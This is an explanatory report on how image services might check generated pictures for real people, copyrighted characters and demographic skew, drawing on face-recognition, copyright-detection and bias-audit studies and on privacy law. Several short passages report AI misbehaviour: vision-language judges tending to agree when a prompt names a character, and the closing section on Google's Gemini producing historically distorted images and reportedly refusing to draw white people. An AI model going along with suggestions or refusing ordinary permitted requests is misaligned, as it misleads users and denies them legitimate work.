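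The researchers tested this on 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia and paired each name with an invented one that looked similar, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They used real photographs only to check the results. The two scores together explained 58% of the variation in how closely the generated faces resembled the real person for the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, and between 33% and 44% for the other three models.

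They also measured how well the scores separated real names from invented ones. The next table gives the chance that the method ranks a random real name above a random invented one, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers split the real names into a more famous half and a less famous half, based on views of each person's Wikipedia page.

| Model | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|
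| Stable Diffusion XL, base | 94.7% | 76.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, Turbo | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 88.8% | 63.9% |
| Flux.1 Schnell | 84.4% | 68.1% |

The figures were lower for less famous people, and close to chance for the least famous tenth of the names. This isn't necessarily a fault, because if a model has never learned a person's face, that person's name should look like an invented one.

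Results also differed between demographic groups, but not consistently. For base Stable Diffusion XL, the scores explained 60% of the variation in likeness for White people, 54% for Asian people and 39% for Black people. For Flux.1 Dev, they explained 44% for men and only 15% for women. Yet base Stable Diffusion XL separated real from invented names best for Black people, at 96%, and worst for Asian people, at 77%. The likeness comparison included only about 65 Black people, so small differences there may be due to chance.

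The researchers don't fully understand the pattern. One possible reason is that face embeddings are less accurate for some groups, which would distort the measure of likeness. They asked people to rate how closely base Stable Diffusion XL's pictures resembled 100 of the public figures. The correlation between these ratings and the embedding similarities was 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. If a service used similar embeddings both to choose its gallery and to match faces, errors could affect the same people at both steps.

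All four models are several generations old, so a service can't learn much about a current generator from the names they recognised. But the method needs only the generated pictures, so a company could run it on a new model, and a person could test her own name without uploading a photograph. One result wouldn't be conclusive, particularly if she shares her name with somebody famous.

### How many training pictures it takes

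In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person a model must be trained on before it can imitate that person. They compared people who appeared more or less often in the training data of existing Stable Diffusion models, because training many models on different numbers of pictures of the same person would cost far too much.

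In one study, researchers selected 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, estimated how many training images showed each person, and generated 1,000 pictures of each. They sorted the people by number of training images and used a statistical method to find the threshold where the likeness suddenly improved. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, it was 527 and 369. Politicians may have needed fewer images because their photographs more often showed them alone.

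The estimates assume that people are about equally easy to learn and that every picture of a person is equally useful. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images but was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. It is also hard to count how many images show a person. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception because the model could imitate her after only 172 images, but the researchers then found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie".

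Judging by the thresholds, these models probably couldn't draw a councillor from her name alone if their training data had only three captioned photographs of her. A newer model might learn a face from fewer pictures, and the researchers don't claim that their numbers apply to other models. The numbers also don't apply when someone trains an existing model further on pictures of one person, where far fewer pictures can be enough.

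Even the people Stable Diffusion 1.1 imitated best had an average similarity of only about 0.5 between their generated and real pictures. Whether that counts as a match depends on the recogniser. EdgeFace's threshold in the phantom leakage study was 0.23, but a service that set a high threshold using pairs of good photographs might miss likenesses that people would recognise.

### Why celebrity detectors don't protect private people

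Some detectors recognise a fixed list of celebrities instead of comparing each face with a gallery. Han and Li (2026) used one made by the GIF company GIPHY in *ForceForget*. They had trained an image model to stop producing sexual content. To test whether it could still draw people, they generated 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities and counted how many the detector recognised.

This is a sensible use of a celebrity detector, because the researchers knew which celebrity each picture was meant to show. An output check doesn't have that information. Given a picture of the councillor, the detector can return either no confident match or the name of a celebrity she resembles. It would return the same kinds of results for an invented face, so "no celebrity found" doesn't mean that the picture shows no real person. High accuracy on celebrities doesn't show that the detector can protect anyone else.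 Adding the councillor would usually require retraining it, as with any classifier for fixed categories.

### The privacy cost of protecting everyone

To recognise every private person, a service would need a database of everyone's faces. Such a database would be a powerful surveillance tool, and a leak would be worse than a leak of passwords because people can't change their faces. It would also work poorly, since with 300 million people in the database and a false match rate of one in a million, each picture would produce about 300 false matches.

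The law also restricts face matching. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a face embedding computed to identify someone is biometric data, although an ordinary photograph usually isn't. The regulation prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person unless an exception applies, and the most realistic exception for an image service is the person's explicit consent. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage. A company therefore couldn't lawfully build its gallery in the EU by collecting everyone's profile pictures.

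The best-known American rules are in Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A private company that collects scans of people's face geometry must tell them in writing why it is doing so and how long it will keep the scans, and must get a written release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, although a 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover for repeated scans. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging feature.

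Instead of enrolling everyone, a service could store the faces only of people who ask for protection and give explicit consent, whether they want to opt out of being depicted or to control how others use their likeness. This greatly reduces the amount of sensitive data. It also reduces false matches. At a rate of one in a million comparisons, a gallery of 1,000 volunteers would wrongly match about one picture in 1,000.

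Voluntary enrolment still leaves a legal question about everyone else, because the matcher has to scan their faces to check whether they are enrolled. In guidance adopted in 2020, European data protection authorities considered a similar case, in which a hotel uses face recognition to greet VIPs who have consented, but its cameras also scan other guests. The authorities concluded that the system would be unlawful unless those guests had also consented. Unlike the hotel, an image service may scan many faces that belong to no real person, but it can't be sure which ones, and an uploaded photograph usually shows a real person.

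American courts have been more lenient on this point. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Illinois law didn't cover the temporary face signatures Facebook computed for people without accounts when their friends uploaded photographs, because the signatures couldn't be used to identify those people. A service that discards the embedding of every unmatched face could make a similar argument in the United States, but relying on that argument in Europe would be unwise.

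Enrolment also doesn't protect people who never think to enrol, such as a teenager whose classmate uploads her photograph. A service could instead compare the finished picture with the upload. The gallery would contain only one face, so at a false match rate of 0.1%, an unrelated face would match one time in a thousand. A match would show that she is still recognisable in the result, without revealing her name. The company would still need a lawful basis for processing her face, but it could delete the embedding as soon as the check finished.

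## Deciding whether a figure is a protected character

Face matching works because a person's face looks much the same across photographs, but a character's appearance can vary far more. Elsa might appear as a plush toy, a stained-glass window or a surfer in a wetsuit, and a child would probably still recognize her.

### Why copy detectors miss a redrawn character

A copy detector looks for altered versions of a stored picture. A common one, SSCD, computes a list of 512 numbers that should hardly change when someone flips a picture, crops it, shifts its colours or replaces the background. *MONET* (2026) used SSCD to remove duplicates from a large image collection. Pairs whose lists had a cosine similarity above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while pairs below it only had related content. A new picture of Elsa on a surfboard isn't an altered version of any film frame, so its similarity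 to every frame would probably be below 0.75, even though it clearly shows her.

Lowering the threshold brings in too many other pictures. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, tested SSCD on generated pictures based on ten famous paintings and ten cartoon characters. Each group had 30 pictures that the researchers considered infringing and 30 that they didn't. SSCD was 90% accurate for the paintings but only 58.33% accurate for the characters, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers had chosen the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

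F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The accuracy and F1 together imply that SSCD flagged all 30 infringing pictures of characters, but also 25 of the other 30. A generated version of *The Starry Night* usually keeps the composition of the painting, so it is much closer to a copy than a new picture of Hello Kitty is.

A service could instead store drawings of each character and compare images using embeddings designed to recognise characters, as a face matcher does with people. Baranwal, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *Re:Cognize*, tried this on Japanese comics, where a character's appearance changes from panel to panel. The best model ranked the right character first 57.2% of the time with a fifth of each character's drawings stored, and about 37% of the time with one drawing per character. Random ranking would have scored about 30% and 13%. A stricter threshold wouldn't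 have helped much, because both right and wrong matches scored above 0.7.

The researchers also let the models add each new drawing to the gallery under the name they had matched it with. Between 62% and 89% of these additions had the wrong name, and when the gallery started with one randomly chosen drawing per character, every model got worse. Correct names would have raised the scores by 22 to 27 percentage points. A service that keeps a gallery of characters should therefore store many drawings of each one and have a person check every addition. Full-colour film characters are probably easier to match than small black-and-white comic figures, so a service may get higher scores than these.

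### Asking a model to name the character

A vision-language model can recognize famous characters without a gallery of reference images. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) used one in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* to measure how often image generators drew 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt named them, and about 48% from descriptions that left out the name. That generator is now old, but the result was early evidence that checking prompts for names isn't enough.

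GPT-4V was the judge. To test it, six of the researchers labelled 200 generated pictures and took the majority view on each. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 82.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. Pairs of human labellers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so people also disagreed about some of the pictures.

GPT-4V was good at recognizing protected characters only when asked whether the picture contained any copyrighted character. When the question named the character, its accuracy fell to 69%. Two other models also did worse when given the name, and on a further 50 characters Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 78% to 49.1%. This is probably because the models tended to agree with the suggestion, as some do with faces. A service can avoid this by asking an open question that doesn't name a character.

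### Deliberate lookalikes

The hardest pictures for such a model are lookalikes, such as a moustached plumber who isn't Mario. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 generated pictures for each of five characters, some showing the character and the rest a deliberate lookalike. For 50 pictures that seemed ambiguous, they asked ten people familiar with the characters whether the figure resembled the target, and used the majority answer as the label. They then asked seven vision-language models whether each picture infringed.

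The next table gives each model's precision, then its recall, when the prompt included no examples. The first row gives what the paper calls the ratio of positive and negative samples.

| | Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man | Superman | Super Mario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.42 / 1 | 0.51 / 1 | 0.43 / 1 | 0.55 / 1 | 0.64 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 / 1 | 0.37 / 1 | 0.44 / 1 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
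| GPT-4o mini | 0.41 / 0.97 | 0.40 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.57 / 1 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| VILA-2.7b | 0.41 / 1 | 0.60 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| Qwen-VL-7b | 0.40 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 1 | 0.50 / 1 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-1b | 0.45 / 0.85 | 0.48 / 1 | 0.48 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 1 | 0.63 / 0.96 |
| Intern-VL2-2b | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.40 / 1 | 0.58 / 0.98 | 0.71 / 0.98 |

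Recall is high almost everywhere, but it means little without the false positive rate, which we have to work out. If the ratio is the share of pictures that really show the character, the Spider-Man set has 82 pictures of Spider-Man and 118 lookalikes. GPT-4o's recall of 1 means it flagged all 82, and its precision of 0.43 means those 82 were 43% of its flags. It therefore flagged about 191 pictures, of which about 109 were lookalikes, giving a false positive rate of about 92%.

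Claude 3.5 seems to have done no better. A check that flags every picture has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives. For every character, Claude's recall was 1 and its precision was within 0.02 of the ratio. If the assumption is right, Claude hardly distinguished the characters from their lookalikes.

The assumption doesn't fit the whole table. If 51% of the Batman pictures showed Batman, a model with a recall of 1 would have a precision of at least 0.51, even if it flagged every picture. GPT-4o's reported precision is 0.37. If the ratio is instead the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, every figure in the table is possible, and GPT-4o flagged about 54% of the Spider-Man lookalikes rather than 92%. The ratio seems more likely to be the share of positives because that closely matches Claude's precision, but then some entries in the table must be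 wrong. Even at 54%, a service using GPT-4o this way would block many original superheroes.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt usually helped. GPT-4o's precision for Spider-Man rose to 0.57 with no loss of recall, which would reduce the share of lookalikes flagged from 92% to about 52%. But Claude's precision for Iron Man rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to explain some of its false alarms. For a Mario lookalike, its answer listed the hat, moustache, overalls and gloves. For a Spider-Man lookalike, its answer cited the web-slinging pose. The researchers had asked for a plausible reason why the picture violated the owner's rights, so the model might have given these reasons whether or not they had led to the flag. But the reasons do fit the results. Copyright protects a distinctive combination of traits, and a model that gives too much weight to a few of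 them, such as a cape and a square jaw, will flag any figure that has those few.

These false positive rates are far higher than a service would see in ordinary use, where most pictures look nothing like Spider-Man. The test covers only five characters, all extremely famous, and models from 2024 or earlier. The labels are also a poor match for the question, because the human labellers judged resemblance while the models had to judge infringement. A model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly saying that a parody of Batman didn't infringe.

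### Newer models

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer vision-language models on the same question. The researchers, most of whom work for Sony AI, used 14,809 pictures collected for 201 characters, celebrities and commercial logos. They asked each model whether the picture contained a character, celebrity or logo and, if so, what it was called.

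The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 of 71.3%, compared with an F1 of about 63% for flagging every picture. Since 6,885 of the pictures were positives, the model's scores imply a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 61%. They also imply a false positive rate of about 48%, which is high given that the researchers hadn't set out to collect lookalikes.

Some of these false alarms may have been correct. The labels recorded whether a picture contained the particular character, celebrity or logo that the researchers had searched for or tried to generate, but the prompt covered any character, celebrity or logo. If a web search for an obscure superhero returned a picture of Superman, the label would apparently be negative, and the model would be marked wrong for recognising him.

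The model was better at naming what it found. When it correctly flagged a picture with a single character, celebrity or logo, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time. Accurate naming matters more to a service with a list, because the service can ignore a flag for any name that isn't on it.

The researchers then used this model to check the output of 14 image generators in March 2026. The model found recognisable characters, celebrities or logos for about 50% of prompts that named them and 27–28% of prompts that only described them. Nobody labelled these images by hand, so some of the matches may be lookalikes.

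The results for Flux.1 Dev, a generator that refused no prompts, suggest how much the false positive rate depends on the pictures. The detector flagged only 1% to 4% of the generator's pictures when the prompts described celebrities without naming them. Many of the descriptions were generic, so most of these pictures probably showed an ordinary-looking man or woman, and the detector almost never misidentified them as somebody famous. But it flagged 59% of the pictures made from 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains.

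Hoag and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights as detectors, so stronger commercial models may do better. The researchers also warn that their detector probably recognises famous characters more often than obscure ones. It found popular characters, celebrities and logos 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, but part of that gap may come from the detector rather than the generators.

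Models seem to do much better when they are given a specific target to look for. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether generated pictures showed the intended target, and it agreed with people on 98 of 100 pictures. But the pictures were generated to show that target, so the result is little evidence of how the model would judge a deliberate lookalike.

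### Comparing a picture with the original

Liu and colleagues' system, CopyJudge, also starts with a known original, but it tries to follow the reasoning of a court. It borrows a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case about software. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) explains that the test divides a program into structural parts, filters out the parts that copyright doesn't protect, and compares what is left. CopyJudge does the same with two pictures, using several copies of GPT-4o:

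1. One copy describes both pictures, covering their composition, themes, colours, textures and any unusual visual elements.
2. Another removes whatever copyright probably doesn't protect, such as generic ideas, common patterns and material in the public domain.
3. Three copies compare the pictures, using the elements that remain. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. Their prompt includes examples that people have already scored.
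4. Each of the three receives the others' answers and can revise its own. The debate ends when no two scores differ by more than a set amount, or after five rounds.
5. A final copy combines the answers into one score. CopyJudge classifies the picture as infringing if the score is above a threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, CopyJudge compared a green, muscular superhero in torn trousers with a green fantasy warrior. It treated green skin and large muscles as common in both genres, noted the different clothing and weapons, and gave a score of only 0.37. GPT-4o mini's explanations lacked this kind of reasoning.

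On the 60 pictures of cartoon characters, CopyJudge was 91.67% accurate, compared with 58.33% for SSCD. Its scores imply that it caught 25 of the 30 infringing pictures and flagged none of the other 30. However, a method that wrongly flags 5% of non-infringing pictures would still have about a 21% chance of flagging none in a set of 30. The researchers also picked the pictures by hand, which probably left out many doubtful cases, and appear to have tuned each method's threshold on the same pictures used to test it.

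CopyJudge did less well on a larger test of 4,000 pairs from D-Rep, a dataset in which people had scored how similar a generated picture was to a real one, from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a score of 4 or more as infringement. CopyJudge was 75.67% accurate, with an F1 of 51.04%. Some of the weaker methods flagged nearly every pair, and their scores imply that about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a check that never flagged anything would have been about 73% accurate. Together with CopyJudge's accuracy and F1, that 27% share implies that it caught slightly less than half of the infringing pairs and that about 55% of its flags were right.

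The researchers tested the parts of the system separately on 200 of these pairs. GPT-4o alone had an F1 of 42.44%. Adding only the debate raised it to 43.48%, adding only the examples scored by people raised it to 48.35%, and the full system reached 51.70%. The whole process took 88.7 seconds per picture, including 75.6 seconds for the comparison and debate, compared with 12.3 seconds for a single call to GPT-4o. Newer models may be faster, but a service that wants a quick improvement should probably add examples before trying a debate.

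CopyJudge is hard to use as an output check mainly because it needs the original. *AMCR* (2025), a later system with the same requirement, argues that copyright owners know their own works and start with an image they suspect. That makes sense in a dispute, but an image service starts with a new picture and perhaps thousands of characters it might infringe. At 88.7 seconds per comparison, checking one picture against 1,000 originals in turn would take about a day.

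A service could shorten the search by asking a vision-language model to name the character, then comparing the picture only with reference drawings of that character. The comparison might rule out some lookalikes that the model mistook for the character. It couldn't help when the model failed to name a character, because the service would never fetch that character's drawings.

### Recognisable, similar or infringing

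Several of these studies use the word "infringement", but they didn't measure it. Recognisability, similarity and infringement are separate questions, and the answers can differ for the same picture. Recognisability is whether people who know Elsa would say that a picture shows her. Similarity is how much of one work appears in another. Infringement is a legal conclusion, which also depends on whether the law protects what was taken, whether the maker had permission, and whether a defence such as fair use applies.

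| Picture | Recognisable? | Similar to an existing work? | Infringing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa surfing, on an unlicensed T-shirt | Yes | In her design, but not in the scene | Probably |
| The same picture, made by a licensed toy designer | Yes | In her design, but not in the scene | No |
| A close copy of the *Mona Lisa* | Yes | Yes | No |
| A close copy of a little-known illustrator's character | Only to her readers | Yes | Probably |

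Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge on ten paintings. At least eight are in the public domain, including the *Mona Lisa*, Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* and Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, so anyone may copy them. The researchers still labelled close copies as infringing. CopyJudge agreed with 26 of the 30 infringement labels, and at least 20 of those 26 pictures must have been copies of public-domain paintings. Its filtering step should have removed everything in those paintings. If CopyJudge had applied copyright law correctly, its score would have been much lower. Its 93.33% accuracy on this set is good evidence that it can recognise a close copy of a painting, but some evidence against its ability to judge infringement.

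The same gap limits what a good recognition score can tell us. Suppose that 95% of a detector's flags name the right character, and that 70% of the pictures of those characters infringe. If the wrongly flagged pictures don't infringe, then the share of all flags that land on infringing pictures is

0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 67%

The 70% is invented, and none of these tests measures the real figure. It might be close to zero at a toy company with a licence from Disney, and close to 100% on a site that sells unlicensed T-shirts. Improving the detector from 95% to 99% would raise the result by only about three percentage points.

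He and colleagues asked whether a picture was similar enough for people to recognise an existing copyrighted character. They argued only that such similarity makes infringement more likely in many countries. That is reasonable, since Disney seldom has much reason to object to an unlicensed picture that nobody would connect with Elsa. Hoag and colleagues likewise state that their detector's judgement isn't a legal conclusion about substantial similarity.

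Better similarity scores wouldn't close the gap either. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested AI judges that score how similar two texts are, based on European copyright law. The AI judges were less reliable in borderline cases than when similarity was very high or very low, and similarity between characters was among the harder things to score. The researchers wrote the test pairs as typical examples of each level of similarity, and they acknowledge that the results don't establish whether a lawyer or court would agree with the AI judges about real disputes. Those disputes tend to be about borderline cases, because few owners would sue over a faint resemblance.

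If a service's rule is to withhold any recognisable picture of a listed character, it can use a recognition score to report how often it enforces that rule. People who know the characters can provide the labels without legal training. The service should not present the score as the share of copyright infringements it prevents.

A detector that depends on fame won't identify the little-known illustrator's character, just as it won't identify the county councillor. To protect the illustrator, the service would need to accept her drawings as references, and the results from Japanese comics suggest that one drawing wouldn't be enough.

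## Checking demographic concepts

A service can store photographs of a councillor or drawings of Elsa, but it can't store a reference image of "a woman", "a Muslim" or "a disabled person", because any woman it chose, for example, would look unlike most others. The categories are also social. Countries define races differently, and people's own account of their gender or religion usually counts for more than a stranger's impression.

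### What a label records

If a model draws someone with short hair and a square jaw, there is no one to ask and no further fact about whether that person is a man. Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that such a figure has only a perceived gender. A detector therefore predicts what its labellers would have called the figure, and labellers from another country might have used different labels.

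Some demographic categories are barely visible in images. Disability, for example, is easy to see when someone uses a wheelchair but not when they have epilepsy. A detector for Muslim women would probably detect little more than headscarves, so it would miss Muslim women who don't wear them and wrongly flag some nuns.

Software can label two groups of people as the same race even when their average skin tones differ. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran face-analysis software on 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators, which labelled about 96% of the people from each generator as white. But on a skin-tone scale from 1 (lightest) to 10, OpenAI's pictures averaged about 3.5, while Google's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1, depending on the prompt. Make-up contributed to the difference, because blush on women's cheeks made their skin measure as darker.

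Software that must choose a label also handles ambiguity badly. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, uses a labeller that can answer "unknown" for sex, race or age. The system then queries the labeller again and discards the picture if the answer is still "unknown". This makes sense for a blurred face, but "unknown" may be the best answer for a clear picture of an androgynous person, and discarding that picture makes the generator's output look more conventional than it is.

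### What captions add and leave out

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, studied what happens when a model describes people in words. They used five categories of harm:

- **Denying self-identification:** imposing an identity on people without their consent.
- **Reifying groups:** treating the link between a visible feature and a social group as natural.
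- **Stereotyping:** repeating oversimplified beliefs that support a social hierarchy.
- **Erasing:** failing to recognise people, attributes or objects associated with a group.
- **Demeaning:** presenting a group as lower in status or less worthy of respect.

Researchers ran VinVL, then a leading captioning model, on 17,360 photographs and compared its captions with labels that people had written. In 65% of the captions, at least one word seemed to be wrong. Of these cases, 68% involved something visible in principle but absent from the picture, 23% involved something a picture can't show, such as a person's mood or occupation, and 9% were too specific. On a second collection, 79% of the captions seemed to have at least one wrong word.

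Wang and colleagues treat both figures as upper bounds. The human labels were incomplete, and the method counted "street" as too specific when the label was "road". Many of the real mistakes also had nothing to do with stereotypes. To find those that might, the researchers scored how strongly each word went with a social group:

P(group and word) − P(group) × P(word)

Suppose half the pictures show women and 4% involve the word "baby". If the two were unrelated, 2% would have both. If 3% have both, the score is 0.01. That is above the researchers' cutoff of 0.005, so a person should look at the captions that wrongly mention a baby.

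VinVL's captions also mentioned a tie less often when a woman wore it than when a man did, even after the researchers controlled for the size and position of the objects. They left out darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but that difference was within the margin of error.

A search for insulting words found 28 captions in the second collection, but the count could range from 7 to 613 depending on how the researchers treated words with several meanings. For example, "clown" is an insult when applied to a politician but a plain description of someone wearing a red nose. Other words are demeaning only when applied to certain people, as when a caption calls a Black man a "boy". A word list alone can't catch these because it contains no information about who is in the picture.

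VinVL is long out of date, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. The categories are still useful for testing an output check, because a caption can make a degrading picture sound harmless by leaving out the degrading part.

### Pictures that demean a group

One user might want a cartoon of a hook-nosed Jewish banker clutching a bag of coins for a neo-Nazi leaflet, another for a school worksheet on 1930s propaganda, and a third for a comic in which the heroine tears down a poster of it. The same cartoon could appear in all three, but only the comic is sure to show its context in the image itself.

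OpenAI's 2025 rules allow hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, as long as the picture doesn't clearly praise an extremist agenda. The output check therefore has to look for praise, but a swastika on a plain background doesn't show whether praise is intended. The user's stated purpose would help settle the worksheet case, although the service can't confirm that purpose.

Identifying the demographic group first doesn't help much in finding hateful images. Viewers recognise a caricature of a banker as Jewish because of the stereotype, so a classifier trained on photographs of real people may have no suitable label for him. A detector that did recognise Jewish people would also flag a respectful portrait of a rabbi. It makes more sense to ask a vision-language model how the picture treats its subject, for example whether it likens people to animals, mocks their worship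 or celebrates violence against them.

The model would also need to account for history. A picture of a footballer holding a banana might be an advert for a healthy snack. But football crowds have thrown bananas at Black players as racist abuse, so a picture of a crowd offering one to a Black player could be hateful even though every object in it is ordinary. The tests should include both kinds of picture. In OpenAI's September 2026 tests, only 0.36% of prompts designed to produce hateful images got a violating picture past the checks, but that figure doesn't measure how often the checks block harmless requests, such as one from a teacher preparing a worksheet.

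### A skew that no single picture shows

Suppose a service draws a man every time someone asks for a doctor. Each picture is acceptable on its own, so a check that looks at one picture at a time will flag nothing. The problem shows only when someone generates many pictures from the same prompt and counts how many show men. *GLEaN* (2026) makes such patterns visible to the public by blending more than 1,000 pictures for each prompt into a single portrait.

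Small samples can mislead. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) includes a test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 with 20 pictures for each of five occupations, in which 70% of the firefighters were men. The 95% margin of error for a share p in n pictures is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 20 percentage points here. With 400 pictures it would be 4.5 points.

Counting men and women misses some skews. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues generated 51,300 faces with 27 models, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Every model's faces scored higher on both of the study's main automated measures of attractiveness when the prompt specified a White person than when it specified a Nigerian person.

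The measures might favour White faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other for photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated pictures. The generators therefore seem to have added to the gap.

But the automated scores and human ratings moved in opposite directions. From version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, the amount by which generated faces outscored photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations to 0.36 in the automated scores. When people rated the faces on a seven-point scale, it rose from 0.97 points to 1.62. A company that relied on the software would have reported an improvement that human viewers didn't see.

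### Entropy and OpenAI's figures

In March 2025, OpenAI measured the demographics of the people its new GPT-4o image generator drew for prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person". When the prompt asked for one person, 79% of the results were male and 21% female.

It also reported the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label of the next picture is. If every picture shows a man, the entropy is 0. If men and women are equally likely, it is 1. For two categories, where p is the share of men, the formula is

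H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A split of 79% to 21% gives an entropy of about 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, probably because it calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then averaged the results.

If each of 100 prompts produces 79% men and 21% women, the pooled entropy and the average entropy per prompt are both 0.74. If 79 of the prompts produce only men and the other 21 produce only women, the pooled entropy is still 0.74, but the average per prompt is 0. OpenAI's average of 0.27 is closer to the second case.

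Another of its measures supports this reading. OpenAI generated 20 results for each prompt and counted the prompts that produced more than one gender.

| Pictures | Male / female | Entropy of the pooled shares | Reported entropy | Prompts with more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, DALL·E 3 | 86% / 14% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 35% |
| One person, GPT-4o | 79% / 21% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 46% |
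| Groups, GPT-4o | 56% / 44% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 100% |

If every prompt for one person had a 79% chance of producing a man each time, about 99% of prompts would have produced both men and women across 20 results. Only 46% did, and the other 54% produced the same gender all 20 times.

A company could therefore reach an even split overall by generating only male doctors and only female nurses. Anyone setting a target for gender balance should measure it within each prompt as well as overall.

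GPT-4o's results for race varied more. It drew 67% of individuals as white and 19% as Black, while DALL·E 3 drew 90% as white and 0% as Black. For GPT-4o, 85% of prompts produced people of more than one race.

### Later figures

OpenAI hasn't published comparable numbers for its newest generators. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its September card for version 2.5 give no demographic shares, only how often the system produced or blocked pictures that broke the rules.

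Balestri audited two models that were current in January 2026, generating 400 pictures from each of four prompts that seem interchangeable. The next table gives the share of pictures that the software labelled as men.

| Prompt | OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
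| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Here too, pooling makes the results look more balanced than they are. For OpenAI's model, entropy is 0.87 when the four prompts are pooled, but averages 0.57 when each prompt is measured separately. Pooling the two companies' pictures gives 38.5% men, which is more balanced than either model's own result. OpenAI's 70.6% isn't evidence of progress from the 79% in 2025, because the earlier prompts included occupations and these don't.

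Different generators can also share the same defaults. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which covers religion, nationality and physical appearance as well as gender and race, found that four models shared some defaults, such as depicting a politician as male and a woman trying on a dress as thin.

### Choosing a baseline

A skew is a departure from an expected mix, which somebody has to choose. In the GPT-image-1 test, 35% of the nurses were men. That is too few for an even split but too many to match the real workforce, since most nurses in most countries are women.

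*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias audits, found that automated audits typically use equal shares for each demographic group as the standard, often without a good justification. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) instead compared eight models with the world's population and found that none matched it. That baseline would suit a poster about humanity, but it would make most of the patients in a Lagos hospital's leaflets Asian, which would look odd.

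The result of an audit can depend on the benchmark it uses. *BAFIS* (2026) compared pictures of German occupations with official labour statistics and found that the models didn't exaggerate the gender differences in the real workforce. An audit with a target of 50% women could have judged the same pictures biased. English prompts also gave more skewed results than German ones.

OpenAI doesn't claim that any one demographic mix is correct. It hopes eventually to adapt the mix to the user's location, which would help a hospital in Lagos but not someone in Oslo making a leaflet for that hospital.

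### How Gemini overcorrected

A demographic correction in Google's Gemini app went badly wrong in February 2024. About three weeks after the app became able to draw people, users began sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Users also complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Google suspended all images of people on 22 February.

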